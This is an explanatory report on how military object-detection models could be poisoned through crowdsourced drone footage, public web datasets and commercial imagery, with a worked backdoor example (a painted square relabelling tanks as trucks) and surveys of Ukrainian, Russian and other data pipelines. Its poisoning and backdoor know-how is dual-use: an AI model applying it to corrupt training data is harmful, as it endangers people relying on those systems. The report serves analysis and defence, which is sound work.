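# Poisoning military image-recognition models through crowdsourced, open-source and commercial imagery

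## How an image-recognition model learns, and how its training data can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model makes the mistakes an attacker wants. It matters to armed forces because they train models to find vehicles, ships, aircraft and people in pictures, and they do not take all of the training pictures themselves. Some come from drone crews and from citizens with phones, some from the public web, and some from companies that sell satellite images and ready-made datasets. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the use of open-source datasets and other people's models as a civilian practice now spreading to military work, because doing without them takes a great deal of time and is sometimes impossible. An adversary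 who gets altered or wrongly labelled pictures into such a source might change what a military model learns without breaking into any military network.

### Training and fine-tuning

An object detector is a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names its class. Its training data are images in which annotators have labelled every object by hand. Each label consists of a box around the object and a class name, such as "tank".

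The model is a very large formula whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs an image through the formula, compares the resulting boxes and class names with the labels, and calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how much they differ. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), a survey, explains that the loss for detectors combines a classification loss, which grows when the predicted class differs from the labelled one, with a localisation loss, which grows as the predicted box moves away from the labelled one. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on more images many thousands of times. It never checks whether a label is true, so if an annotator labelled a tank as a truck, answering "truck" lowers the loss.

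Developers usually start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The textbook chapter *Fine-Tuning* describes how to do this for a simple classifier. The developer replaces the pretrained model's last layer with a new output layer that has one output per new category, keeps the other layers, and trains the model on the small dataset. The new layer learns from scratch, while the old layers change only slightly. Fine-tuning helps most when the specialised dataset is much smaller than the general one, as it often is in military work. Liezenga and colleagues could gather 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks, with 2,438 labelled objects, and used them to fine-tune pretrained detectors from the widely used YOLO family. By comparison, COCO, a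 standard general-purpose detection dataset, has 118,287 training images.

Manipulated images can therefore affect the model through the large general dataset or the small specialised one, and each image makes up a far larger share of the small one. One per cent of the TNO vehicle set is 15 images, compared with almost 1,200 for COCO.

### Measuring performance on held-out images

Developers test a detector by comparing its output with the labels on images that were kept out of training. A predicted box rarely matches the labelled box exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box commonly counts as correct if its class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5.

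Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If a test set holds 100 tanks and the detector reports 90, of which 81 are right, precision is 81/90 = 0.90 and recall is 81/100 = 0.81. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is about 0.85. A detector also attaches a confidence to each box, and raising the minimum confidence generally gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over all classes. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports the two usual variants, mAP@50, which uses the 0.5 overlap rule, and mAP@50–95, which averages over increasingly strict overlap rules from 0.5 to 0.95.

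All of these figures apply only to the kinds of image in the test set, and one family of attacks depends on this limitation.

### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens afterwards, when the attacker changes what the finished model receives, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. Using a paint scheme to confuse a detector already in service is evasion, but slipping mislabelled photographs of that paint scheme into the training data for a later model is poisoning.

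Poisoners can have different aims. The crudest is to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and dates the first known poisoning attack of any kind to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. A targeted attack makes the model fail on a few chosen cases, such as one type of launcher, and work properly on the rest. A backdoor makes the model err when a trigger is present, such as a painted patch, a sticker or an everyday object, and behave normally otherwise. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, because the attacker has to put the trigger in the training images and later in front of the finished model.

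A detector can be wrong in more ways than a model that gives one name to a whole picture. Liezenga and colleagues list misnaming an object, putting the box around it in the wrong place, reporting too many objects and reporting none.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the labels are wrong. In dirty-label poisoning, an image carries a false label, such as a picture of a tank labelled "truck". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image but leaves the label correct. Small changes to the pixels can move the model's internal description of one class towards another, so that the model learns a false association even from a correct label. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples but rest on a more realistic assumption, since attackers often cannot write the labels. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus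 tools assign the label. Somebody who uploads a photograph that a military contractor will later annotate is in much the same position.

### Notation, and what a success rate leaves out

The poisoning rate is *r* = *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training images and *m* is the number that the attacker has manipulated. The trained model is then tested for its performance on clean images, using whichever of the measures above suits the task, and for the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts on the trained model that produce the attacker's intended error. For a backdoor, an attempt is an image that contains the trigger.

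Poisoning rates in published work differ enormously, and a rate from one task is a poor guide to another. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 images to a face-recognition dataset of some 600,000, or roughly 0.008%, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Liezenga and colleagues tried rates of 20 to 40% on their vehicle detectors.

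The attack success rate is also easy to misread, especially for detectors. A model that mislabels half of all tanks as trucks will also mislabel half of the marked tanks, which would look like a 50% success rate even without a backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues encountered a similar problem, with errors on unmarked images often as frequent as errors on marked ones. For attacks meant to make objects disappear, *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports success rates of 1.0, but in many cases the model may simply have stopped reporting the class altogether. A detector can also put two boxes on one object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, re-examined an older misnaming attack that scored 99.45% on one detector and found that the detector still reported the correct class for 75.94% of the marked objects. In such a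 case, an operator would see both "truck" and "tank" on the same vehicle, which is confusing but does not fully disguise the tank. A success rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the error rate on unmarked images and a count of how often the detector still reports the true class.

### A truck, a tank and a painted mark

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pictures of single vehicles, 500 of trucks and 500 of tanks. An attacker manipulates 50 of the tank pictures so that each hull has a white painted square and each label reads "truck". Here *n* = 1,000, *m* = 50 and *r* = 5%.

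Leave the boxes aside and suppose that the model reduces every picture to two numbers. The number *v* describes the vehicle's shape, +1 for a truck and −1 for a tank. The number *k* is 1 if the white square is there and 0 if it isn't. The model computes a score

*s* = *a*·*v* + *b*·*k*

and answers "truck" if *s* is positive, "tank" if it is negative. Training has to find *a* and *b*. The 950 honest pictures push *a* to a positive value, since shape predicts their labels perfectly. They put no pressure at all on *b*, because *k* is zero in every one of them. The 50 marked pictures have *v* = −1 and *k* = 1, so their score is *b* − *a*, and their labels demand a positive score. The cheapest way to lower the loss is to raise *b* until it exceeds *a*. No picture pulls it back down.

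The resulting model classifies marked tanks as trucks and gets everything else right. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a backdoor as a learned shortcut from trigger to target, and *b* is that shortcut. Testing the model on new pictures without white squares cannot reveal it, because *k* is zero in all of them and every score equals *a*·*v* whatever the value of *b*. More such pictures would not help, and neither would taking the test set from the same contaminated collection. Some test pictures would then show marked tanks, but they would also be labelled "truck", so the program would count the model's errors as correct answers.

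If the attacker had changed the 50 labels without painting anything, no visible feature would separate those tanks from the other 450. The model could only memorise them one by one or become less sure about tanks in general, and an ordinary test has a fair chance of detecting that.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran nearly this experiment on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, using 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square into a corner of some images and relabelled those images as zero. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on clean images went from 0.9005 to 0.9010, a difference of one test image, and the attack success rate was 0.9856. Giving random wrong labels to 5% of the images instead reduced accuracy to 0.8765, and doing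 so to 20% reduced it to 0.8300. The size of this drop depends on the model. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point with 20% of its labels wrong.

A square that always sits in the same corner of a tiny picture is about the easiest trigger for a model to learn. On a real hull, the square's size, angle and lighting would vary, and the model would have to locate objects as well as name them. Backdoors also seem to make detectors less accurate on clean images. In *DETOUR* (2026), three older attacks lowered mAP@50 on such images by about 4% on average. A developer might not notice this drop, because detecting it requires a clean model trained on the same task, and a developer who suspects nothing doesn't have one.

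### Five conditions for an attack through an outside source

In the example the attacker simply had 50 pictures in the training set. Somebody who works through an outside source has to get them there, and an attack of this kind succeeds only if all of the following hold:

1. The manipulated material enters the source.
2. The developer selects it for training.
3. It survives review and relabelling.
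4. The model learns the intended error from it.
5. For a backdoor, the trigger appears before the sensor in use.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, regards data collection as the stage most exposed to interference, because developers with limited resources rely on public and outsourced data of uncertain reliability. A manipulated picture in such a source may still never be used for training. A military developer may take only a few thousand of the source's millions of pictures, and filters that remove duplicates or blurred frames may discard the manipulated ones by accident. However, Hershkovitz also warns that cleaning may remove small irregularities that might have revealed tampering.

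Relabelling can defeat a dirty-label attack. If the developer's own annotators label the 50 marked tanks afresh, they will write "tank", and the white square will be paired with the correct label. Relabelling does not stop a clean-label attack, because the labels were already correct. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four standard datasets and found that annotators who see a proposed class name tend to confirm it, clearly so in some datasets and hardly at all in another. An annotator who checks a supplied label is thus a weaker safeguard than one who starts from a blank image. On their broadest count, which includes tiny and half-hidden objects, wrong class names affected between 0.1 and 2.6% of the original labels, while missing boxes amounted to between 8.4 and 57.4%. Because missing boxes are so much more common, a box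 deleted by an attacker is more likely than a wrong name to pass for ordinary carelessness.

A detector trained on poisoned images also does not always learn the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues found that existing attacks on detectors could fail even at substantially higher poisoning rates, and they judge data poisoning alone an unreliable way to implant a strong backdoor in a detector. Their own attack is more effective, but it assumes the adversary controls the training process, and someone who only supplies images does not.

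General degradation and targeted errors require only the first four conditions because they need no trigger. A backdoor also needs someone to paint, hang or park the trigger where the camera will record it at a usable size and angle. A painted square that is clearly visible to a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work on traffic signs in which backdoors trained with digitally inserted triggers worked poorly with physical triggers.

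The chance that a backdoor attack works is the product *p*₁·*p*₂·*p*₃·*p*₄·*p*₅, where each factor is the chance that one condition holds given that the earlier ones do. No single body of evidence covers all five conditions. Evidence about entry includes measurements of how much of a dataset an outsider can replace and records of fakes in circulation. Evidence about selection includes procurement papers and dataset descriptions, and evidence about review includes tests of detection methods and provenance checks, which trace where an image came from. Researchers who mix their own poisoned images into a training set assume the first three conditions and measure the fourth, sometimes with a physical trigger that tests part of the fifth. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time in such an experiment may therefore still have a very small chance of success in the field. Likewise, a source can be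 open to manipulation without containing manipulated images, and it can contain them without any military model having learned from them.

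## Drone footage and citizen reports: what the public record shows

Ukraine and Russia both keep archives of combat drone video and let arms developers train models on them. Most public knowledge of these archives comes from the ministries that run them, companies that sell or label footage, and reporters who interviewed both. These accounts are fairly detailed about how much video exists and who may use it, but contain very little about how anyone checks the frames and labels before training.

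### From the drone to the archive

A Ukrainian drone crew's video can reach the defence ministry through DELTA, a system that puts reports from many sources onto one digital map of the battlefield. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the volunteer group Aerorozvidka started DELTA in 2016 and handed it to the ministry in 2023. DELTA also takes in data from satellites, stationary cameras and other sensors, along with scouts' reports and information from allies.

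A second CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives the fullest account of what happens next, drawing on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Live drone feeds run through VEZHA, DELTA's streaming service. Software ranks busy feeds above reconnaissance flights over empty fields. Several operators can watch one stream and log what they notice, such as a tank's position or a destroyed vehicle, with a screenshot and details for the map. A frame may therefore carry a human description before anybody considers it for training. CSIS does not say whether these log entries become training labels.

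OCHI is a separate system, run by a Ukrainian non-profit. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported for Reuters that it centralised feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews and had collected two million hours of video since 2022, with five or six terabytes arriving every day. Its developers built it to let commanders watch all the nearby drones on one screen, and began storing the video only later, when they realised it could be a record of the war. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Hunder that the footage could train models to spot targets and judge how well weapons work, but he named no model that had been trained on it. He was talking to representatives of foreign allies but would not give details.

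How OCHI relates to the ministry's own archives is unclear. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes Dmitriev as an adviser to the defence ministry, but that doesn't establish a technical link. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, gives the same two million hours, or 228 years, for a state portal that Ukraine opened to allies in March 2026. OCHI's total should have grown well past that by then, so the number looks like the old OCHI figure attached to a different archive. The ministry's announcements about its training platforms do not mention OCHI. It is safest to treat OCHI as a very large store of possible training material, since nobody has documented its use in training.

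### Choosing the frames

The ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 as a group of volunteers. According to CSIS, they first trained models on annotated footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were moving. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the columns stopped. The team then turned to drone video, in which the same vehicle appears at very different angles, sizes and resolutions, and built what CSIS calls a "universal military data set".

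The collection now open to developers under the name Avengers Labs presumably descends from that dataset. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that it contains 5 million annotated frames, covering tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Most of the data come directly from DELTA, and the ministry does not name the other sources. It is still adding data.

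At 30 frames a second, five million frames would make only about 46 hours of continuous video, whereas the ministry's detection software alone processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. Almost none of what the drones film becomes training data, so the people who choose the frames strongly influence what the models learn. The ministry describes its criterion for new data only as practical value in combat. Yurii Myronenko, its inspector general, similarly said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that data with direct operational relevance have priority. Neither statement specifies who chooses the frames or whether a second person reviews the choice.

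Any particular frame from an attacker is unlikely to be selected for training, but some frames probably have a better chance than others. CSIS reports that the developers concentrate on what human viewers find hardest, such as small objects in poor footage, and retrain often to keep up with new decoys and camouflage. A strange-looking vehicle may well be more likely to be selected than an ordinary one.

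The Avengers team also found that small, specialised models analyse drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model, so it filters the large dataset into smaller ones, such as footage from one kind of drone. Filtering can raise the poisoning rate, because manipulated frames that make up a negligible share of the whole archive could be a noticeable share of the subset a developer uses if they all came from one kind of camera.

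To test the models, the team built a validation dataset that shares no content with the training dataset. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, the validation set includes tanks in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. This is a better test than holding back a random part of the training collection. It is less useful against poisoning if the same people labelled both datasets, because anyone who misnames a vehicle in one will probably misname it in the other. CSIS doesn't report whether they did.

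### Who draws the boxes

The defence ministry did not have enough people to label the footage itself. CSIS reports that volunteers and private-sector teams helped, and that the Avengers team wrote formal labelling standards to keep their work consistent. The standards cover matters such as resolution, season and metadata. A common standard stops volunteers from labelling the same vehicle differently, for example as a truck and as an armoured carrier, but it does little to stop someone who follows the format and deliberately enters a false label.

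The team also developed models to help the analysts annotate, which speeds up the work. But Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators tend to confirm a class name they are shown, and that applies here too. If an assisting model has learned a false name, annotators could accept its suggestions in good faith and carry the error into the next round of labels.

The Ukrainian labelling company Label Your Data worked on three military projects without profit, according to its chief executive in *Data Annotation During The War* (Naminas, 2023), an interview on the company's own site. The first project trained models to recognise camouflaged equipment and soldiers in drone video. Five annotators worked on it for the first several months, then one full-time employee, and together they spent more than 2,000 hours. In March and April 2022, some of them were labelling footage of occupied Bucha and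 Irpin, their home towns. By January 2023, the remaining annotator had become a verifier who supervised new volunteers.

The second project concerned sound recordings. In the third, annotators labelled drone footage of artillery strikes to help gunners correct their aim. The company supplied the annotation software, handled uploading and verification, and trained volunteers from Lviv Polytechnic National University.

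So students or others from a civilian university labelled combat video for a military purpose, or at least trained to do so. Nothing in the interview links them to the Avengers project. Naminas never names DELTA either, although her description of the first project, built on NATO standards since 2016, matches what CSIS writes about DELTA's origins. She mentions verification but doesn't say what share of the labels verifiers rechecked or whether anyone vetted the volunteers. She reports no cases of deliberate mislabelling. Her account is almost four years old, and the ministry may have changed its arrangements since.

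### Who trains on the frames

Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that developers using the Avengers data send their training and validation code to the ministry's platform, where the training runs, and "cannot copy or extract the data itself". He said that the platform follows NIST security guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Interfax-Ukraine also quotes the prime minister as saying that companies train models without direct access to sensitive databases.

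Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reviews applicants and excludes firms whose owners or managers have ties to Russia, firms that own businesses there, firms under sanctions, and firms located or operating in occupied territory. A government resolution of March 2026 lists all the criteria.

The same ministry statement confirms that a military model has learned from this footage. The ministry trained its own detection system on the Avengers dataset and uses it in DELTA. By the ministry's account, the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This claim about recall is hard to assess because the ministry does not explain how it counted the targets that the system missed and gives no figure for false alarms. Hunder had earlier reported another ministry figure, 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment spotted per week. A system could reach both figures and still have a hidden error on one type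 of vehicle, so neither figure shows whether the data are clean.

Foreign governments are now joining. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports the defence minister's March announcement. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, describes an April partnership with Germany covering data from DELTA and other systems, followed by the British agreement of 24 August, which made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs itself. According to the UK government's press release on that agreement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, the data come from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. British firms face the same restriction as Ukrainian ones. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*,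 reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, and that the British ministry was inviting proposals from up to a dozen companies.

It is too early to say that British target recognition depends on this archive. The press release names three pilot companies and describes two projects, neither of which is an image-recognition model. One is a security sensor made from buried fibre-optic cable, and the other is a low-power computer chip. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who said three days after the signing that Britain was only considering using the archive for target recognition.

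Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine launched in January 2026, is a narrower platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers. Service members collected the material for the datasets, and developers must pass a security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) reported that only Ukrainian firms could use it at first. By June more than 100 had access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, which also asserts that real-world data significantly improve recognition accuracy but gives no measurement. None of these accounts explains who labels the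 images.

### Footage from outside the state archives

Ukrainian developers can also train a model without the ministry's data. CSIS reports that companies build datasets from their own battlefield operations or from open-source material on social media. In one documented case, the firm ZIR System trained its software on open-source data, according to CSIS. The firm sells a module that detects infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery, tanks and other targets and can guide a strike drone to them. CSIS does not identify the sources of the data or describe how the company screened them, and nothing in its account suggests that any of the images were manipulated.

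Another route is to buy the video. The Virginia company Enabled Intelligence offers a library of more than half a million hours of drone footage from the war, already labelled for aerial objects, vehicles and activity on the ground. In DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, calls the collection validated, ready for training, and open to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. He did not disclose the sources of the footage or name the company's defence customers. Enabled Intelligence also holds a large US government labelling contract that supports Project Maven, which the next section covers, but the article does not connect the Ukrainian footage to that work.

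The library's main selling point is that buyers can skip most of the labelling and validation, the step that would defeat a dirty-label attack. Buyers who use the supplied labels rely on Enabled Intelligence's checks and on whoever supplied the video. The company may keep excellent records of its checks and the video's sources and share them privately with customers, but outsiders can't tell. Kant's silence about the sources isn't evidence of a problem with them, since the company has obvious security and commercial reasons to protect its suppliers.

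### Russia's platform

On 12 October 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced its own service for training military neural networks. Звезда's *МО РФ создало сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения* (2026), a report from the ministry's television channel, describes a store of prepared video showing the results of drone strikes, including those by first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. More than 40 organisations that train neural networks already have access, and the ministry has written a single classification scheme so that they all describe objects the same way.

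The Russian ministry, unlike the Ukrainian one, has announced that developers send material back to it. They upload the results of their work, the service checks that the results are complete and follow the classification scheme's format, and the ministry can then use them to build and train its own networks. *Российским производителям БПЛА открыли доступ к военным данным для обучения ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, describes the same two checks. Sputnik's English version of the announcement, *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), omits the return of results and focuses on encryption and authentication.

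A box labelled "truck" around a tank is complete and correctly formatted, so it would pass both checks. The ministry may run further checks it hasn't announced, and it has not said what the "results" contain. If they include labels, as the classification scheme suggests, a careless or compromised developer among the 40 could affect models the ministry trains centrally.

*Минобороны запустило сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения. Подробности* (2026), published in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, describes the archive as video of successful drone use. An archive of successes mostly shows vehicles that a pilot found and hit. It would presumably also include any decoy that a pilot hit and reported as real, and that decoy would be mislabelled even though the footage was genuine and the pilot reported it in good faith.

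### Citizen reports

Ukrainians have reported a very large number of sightings to the authorities, many with pictures. The best-known channel is eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a Telegram chatbot that the Ministry of Digital Transformation launched about two weeks into the full-scale invasion. According to AppleInsider's *Ukrainians using Telegram chatbot to track Russian troop movements & target attacks*, users log in through Diia, the state's identity app, report what troops or equipment they saw and exactly where, and attach a photograph or video if they can. The minister responsible, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the login was meant to ensure "that saboteurs cannot spam fake photos or videos", so the authorities expected fakes from the start. By June 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Public intelligence*, some 674,000 people had used the chatbot.

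Ukraine's security service, the SSU, runs a different chatbot that promises anonymity, so the service cannot rely on knowing who sent a report and checks the content instead. Ilya Vitiuk, then head of its cyber department, said the service had received over 100,000 reports, verified them through its own intelligence and drone operators, compared them with satellite data and passed them to the artillery. He credited this process with several hundred effective hits.

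A login ties a report to a person, which discourages mass fakery and lets the authorities block an account. It can't show that a photograph is genuine or recent, and an honest person may pass on a fake. Cross-checking can catch such a picture, but it is meant to establish whether a vehicle is really at a given place. A poisoning attack could therefore use a photograph of a real vehicle in the right place, which would pass even if somebody had altered small details of the image or the sender had named the wrong type of vehicle.

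None of the sources consulted documents the use of citizens' submissions to train an image-recognition model. The sources describe the submissions only as intelligence tips. Fedorov calls eVorog "public intelligence", Vitiuk speaks of targets for artillery, and CSIS lists civilian chatbot reports among the military's text data, separately from its imagery. As CSIS describes ePPO, an app for reporting missiles and drones overhead, it involves no pictures. A verified user selects the type of object and presses a button, and the software estimates a flight path.

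A citizen's photograph could conceivably have been selected for labelling and reached a training set. CSIS reports that DELTA takes in information from informants in occupied territory who use government apps and chatbots, and DELTA supplies most of the Avengers frames. Such photographs seem poorly suited to training, though, because the developers want footage that resembles what a particular drone's camera will see, not pictures taken from a roadside or a kitchen window. Ground-level road cameras used in 2022 had already become less useful once the fighting changed.

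### Who can add or alter a frame or a label

The table sets out the people who have a hand in the data at each step, with the checks that public accounts describe.

| Step | Who can add or alter something | Check described in public |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Drone crews; the enemy, by arranging what the camera sees | None at this step |
| Ukrainian archives | Crews who send video; operators who log events; system staff | Security audits of the Avengers platform |
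| Selection for Avengers | Unnamed staff | Practical value in combat |
| Labelling | Volunteers, private teams, models that assist analysts | Written standards; a verifier, in one company's account |
| Training on Ukrainian platforms | Approved developers, who run code on the data | Vetting of firms; no copying of Avengers data |
| Russian platform | More than 40 organisations that upload results | Completeness and format |
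| Enabled Intelligence's library | Undisclosed suppliers; whoever labels the video | The company's own validation |
| Citizen chatbots | Identified users of eVorog; anonymous users of the SSU's chatbot | Login for eVorog; cross-checking for the SSU |

Most of the published safeguards on the training platforms, including vetting, encryption and the ban on copying, are meant to keep Russia and Ukraine from obtaining each other's footage. They also help against poisoning by keeping outsiders out, but they do not detect false labels entered by authorised users. The Ukrainian ministry has not announced whether developers at Avengers Labs can add or correct labels. If they can only run code, a hostile developer could corrupt its own model but not the shared dataset.

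A Russian unit has no account in DELTA, but it can influence what Ukrainian drones film, and Ukrainian units can likewise influence what Russian drones film. CSIS notes that both armies regularly deploy inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. These decoys are meant to waste ammunition, and any effect on model training would be a by-product unless someone planned it. A decoy would have that effect only if an analyst mistakenly labelled it as real and the frame was selected for the training data.

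Nobody in these accounts reports finding a deliberately manipulated frame or label in any of the archives, or describes looking for one, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the archives are clean.

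## Web images, public datasets and commercial satellite pictures: what the public record shows

A drone archive contains only images of what the crews have flown over. A navy that wants to recognise another navy's destroyers, or an army preparing for a war that hasn't started, has few pictures of its own, so it has to find them on the web or buy them from satellite companies. These sources are well documented where researchers have published papers about their datasets, but there is little public information about how armed forces use the images.

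### Scraped photographs and pretrained models

Most web photographs that influence a military model probably do so through the pretrained model it is built on, before the military developer has chosen any pictures. Developers accept this because military pictures are scarce. A large collection of ordinary photographs can teach a model about edges, textures, wheels and shadows, which a few hundred pictures of a missile launcher cannot. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody checks the big open datasets image by image, since most contain too many images.

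In a dataset such as COCO, annotators drew the labels. Many newer models learn from photographs paired with whatever text accompanied them on the web. The author of a caption has then in effect written the label, and no annotator stands in between. (How many of these images an outsider can replace is a matter for measurement, which the next section takes up.)

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write that commercial laboratories are already working with armed forces to fine-tune foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on military data. Companies often train these models on material scraped from the public web or bought from data brokers. Khlaaf and her colleagues worry mainly about personal data, but they also argue that such models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems, and that it may be necessary to keep the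 models separate from those systems. Their examples for imagery are mostly proposals and sales pitches, including the idea that pictures generated by OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers make sense of a battlefield, and a presentation to US Special Operations Command in which the data company Scale AI offered an "AI ammo-factory". Neither example is a recognition model in service whose pretraining images anyone has traced.

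The case of the Ukrainian firm ZIR System, described in the previous section, is firmer evidence that public images are used directly.

Developers who need pictures of particular equipment usually search news sites, military press pages and map services by hand, save the images and draw boxes around the equipment. Ship-detection researchers work in much the same way. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 76 papers on ship detection and related work and found that most of the datasets came from public sources, such as Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites and images scraped from Google Earth. Several widely used Chinese academic datasets also consist of scraped Google Earth images.

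Intelligence agencies also collect web photographs, but not necessarily to train models. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the armed forces, lists social media photographs among its open sources in its capabilities guide (NGA, 2025). The agency describes them as a way to confirm events in combination with other evidence.

### The Zhousidun dataset

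In August 2023, Gupta and colleagues at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, part of the University of California, came across a dataset called Zhousidun on Roboflow, a website where people share labelled images and train models. The name means "Zeus's Shield", the colloquial Chinese term for Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for air and missile defence. The dataset has 608 images, some taken from the ground or at an oblique angle and some from satellites. The researchers used legible hull numbers to identify 48 American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, as well as ships from Japan, South Korea, Norway, Spain and Australia. Three images showed Chinese ships.

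Ship datasets nearly always have one box around each whole ship, but Zhousidun's makers boxed the radars on the superstructure and the missile launch cells towards the bow and stern. Gupta's team offers two possible reasons. A model trained on these boxes could help aim a weapon at the Aegis equipment itself. It could also distinguish destroyers from other ships by looking for a part that other ships lack.

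Many of the pictures carried the watermarks of news outlets, and the satellite images were all low-quality screenshots from Google Earth. The team traced most of the oblique photographs to media and military outlets. One, of the USS Paul Hamilton, was an official US Navy release, so some of the training data came from the navy whose ships the model was supposed to find. Nothing suggests that the Navy altered the pictures, but a ship's owner is often the best source of photographs of it and decides which ones to release.

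The Navy had released that photograph at 2,274 by 1,494 pixels, and Roboflow resized it to a 640-by-640 square, which visibly distorted the ship. Routine resizing like this might weaken a clean-label attack that depends on fine pixel changes, but it would do much less to a large painted mark.

To see what a model could learn from the dataset, the team trained a YOLOv8-large detector on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51, where it reached an mAP@50 of 0.926. That figure is slightly inflated because it is the best score the model reached on those 51 images at any point in training. The team then built a 3D model of an Arleigh Burke destroyer in a moderate sea and rendered it from all around and above, as a small drone or a satellite might see it. The detector's mAP@50 fell to 0.45 on these images. Precision was 0.87 but recall was only 0.26, so the detector missed about three quarters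 of the radars and launch cells but was usually right about those it did report. Recall fell further, to 0.18, at steep, satellite-like angles.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a military would be unlikely to field such a detector, though they think it is a good starting point for one also trained on a few real images. The detector was trained on photographs and tested on computer graphics, which may account for part of the drop, and the team had no real drone footage of the ships for comparison. They chose YOLOv8 because they assumed the Chinese military would use something similar, since the best methods are public. The experiment therefore measures what anyone could do with Zhousidun, but it cannot establish what the Chinese navy has.

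Very little is known about who made Zhousidun. It has been attributed to ShanghaiTech University because the Roboflow account is named "shanghaitech-faxfj". The team thinks somebody published the dataset by accident, because its subject is military and its origin appears to be academic. But they also write that its creator could have been a university researcher, a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. The paper's abstract presents the work as a way of analysing military AI models, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. No one has shown that a military model was trained on Zhousidun, or that any of its images were manipulated.

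Like the Berkeley team, a developer who wanted to use the dataset would have a set of plausible boxes and a username.

### From the satellite to the dataset

Many people also handle commercial satellite pictures, but most of them work for a known company or agency. The best-documented example is xView, a public dataset with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), NGA built it with DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with technology companies, to encourage new methods for national security and disaster response. In *xView* (2018), Lam, Kuzma and colleagues describe each step of building the dataset. One of them worked for DigitalGlobe, which supplied the imagery.

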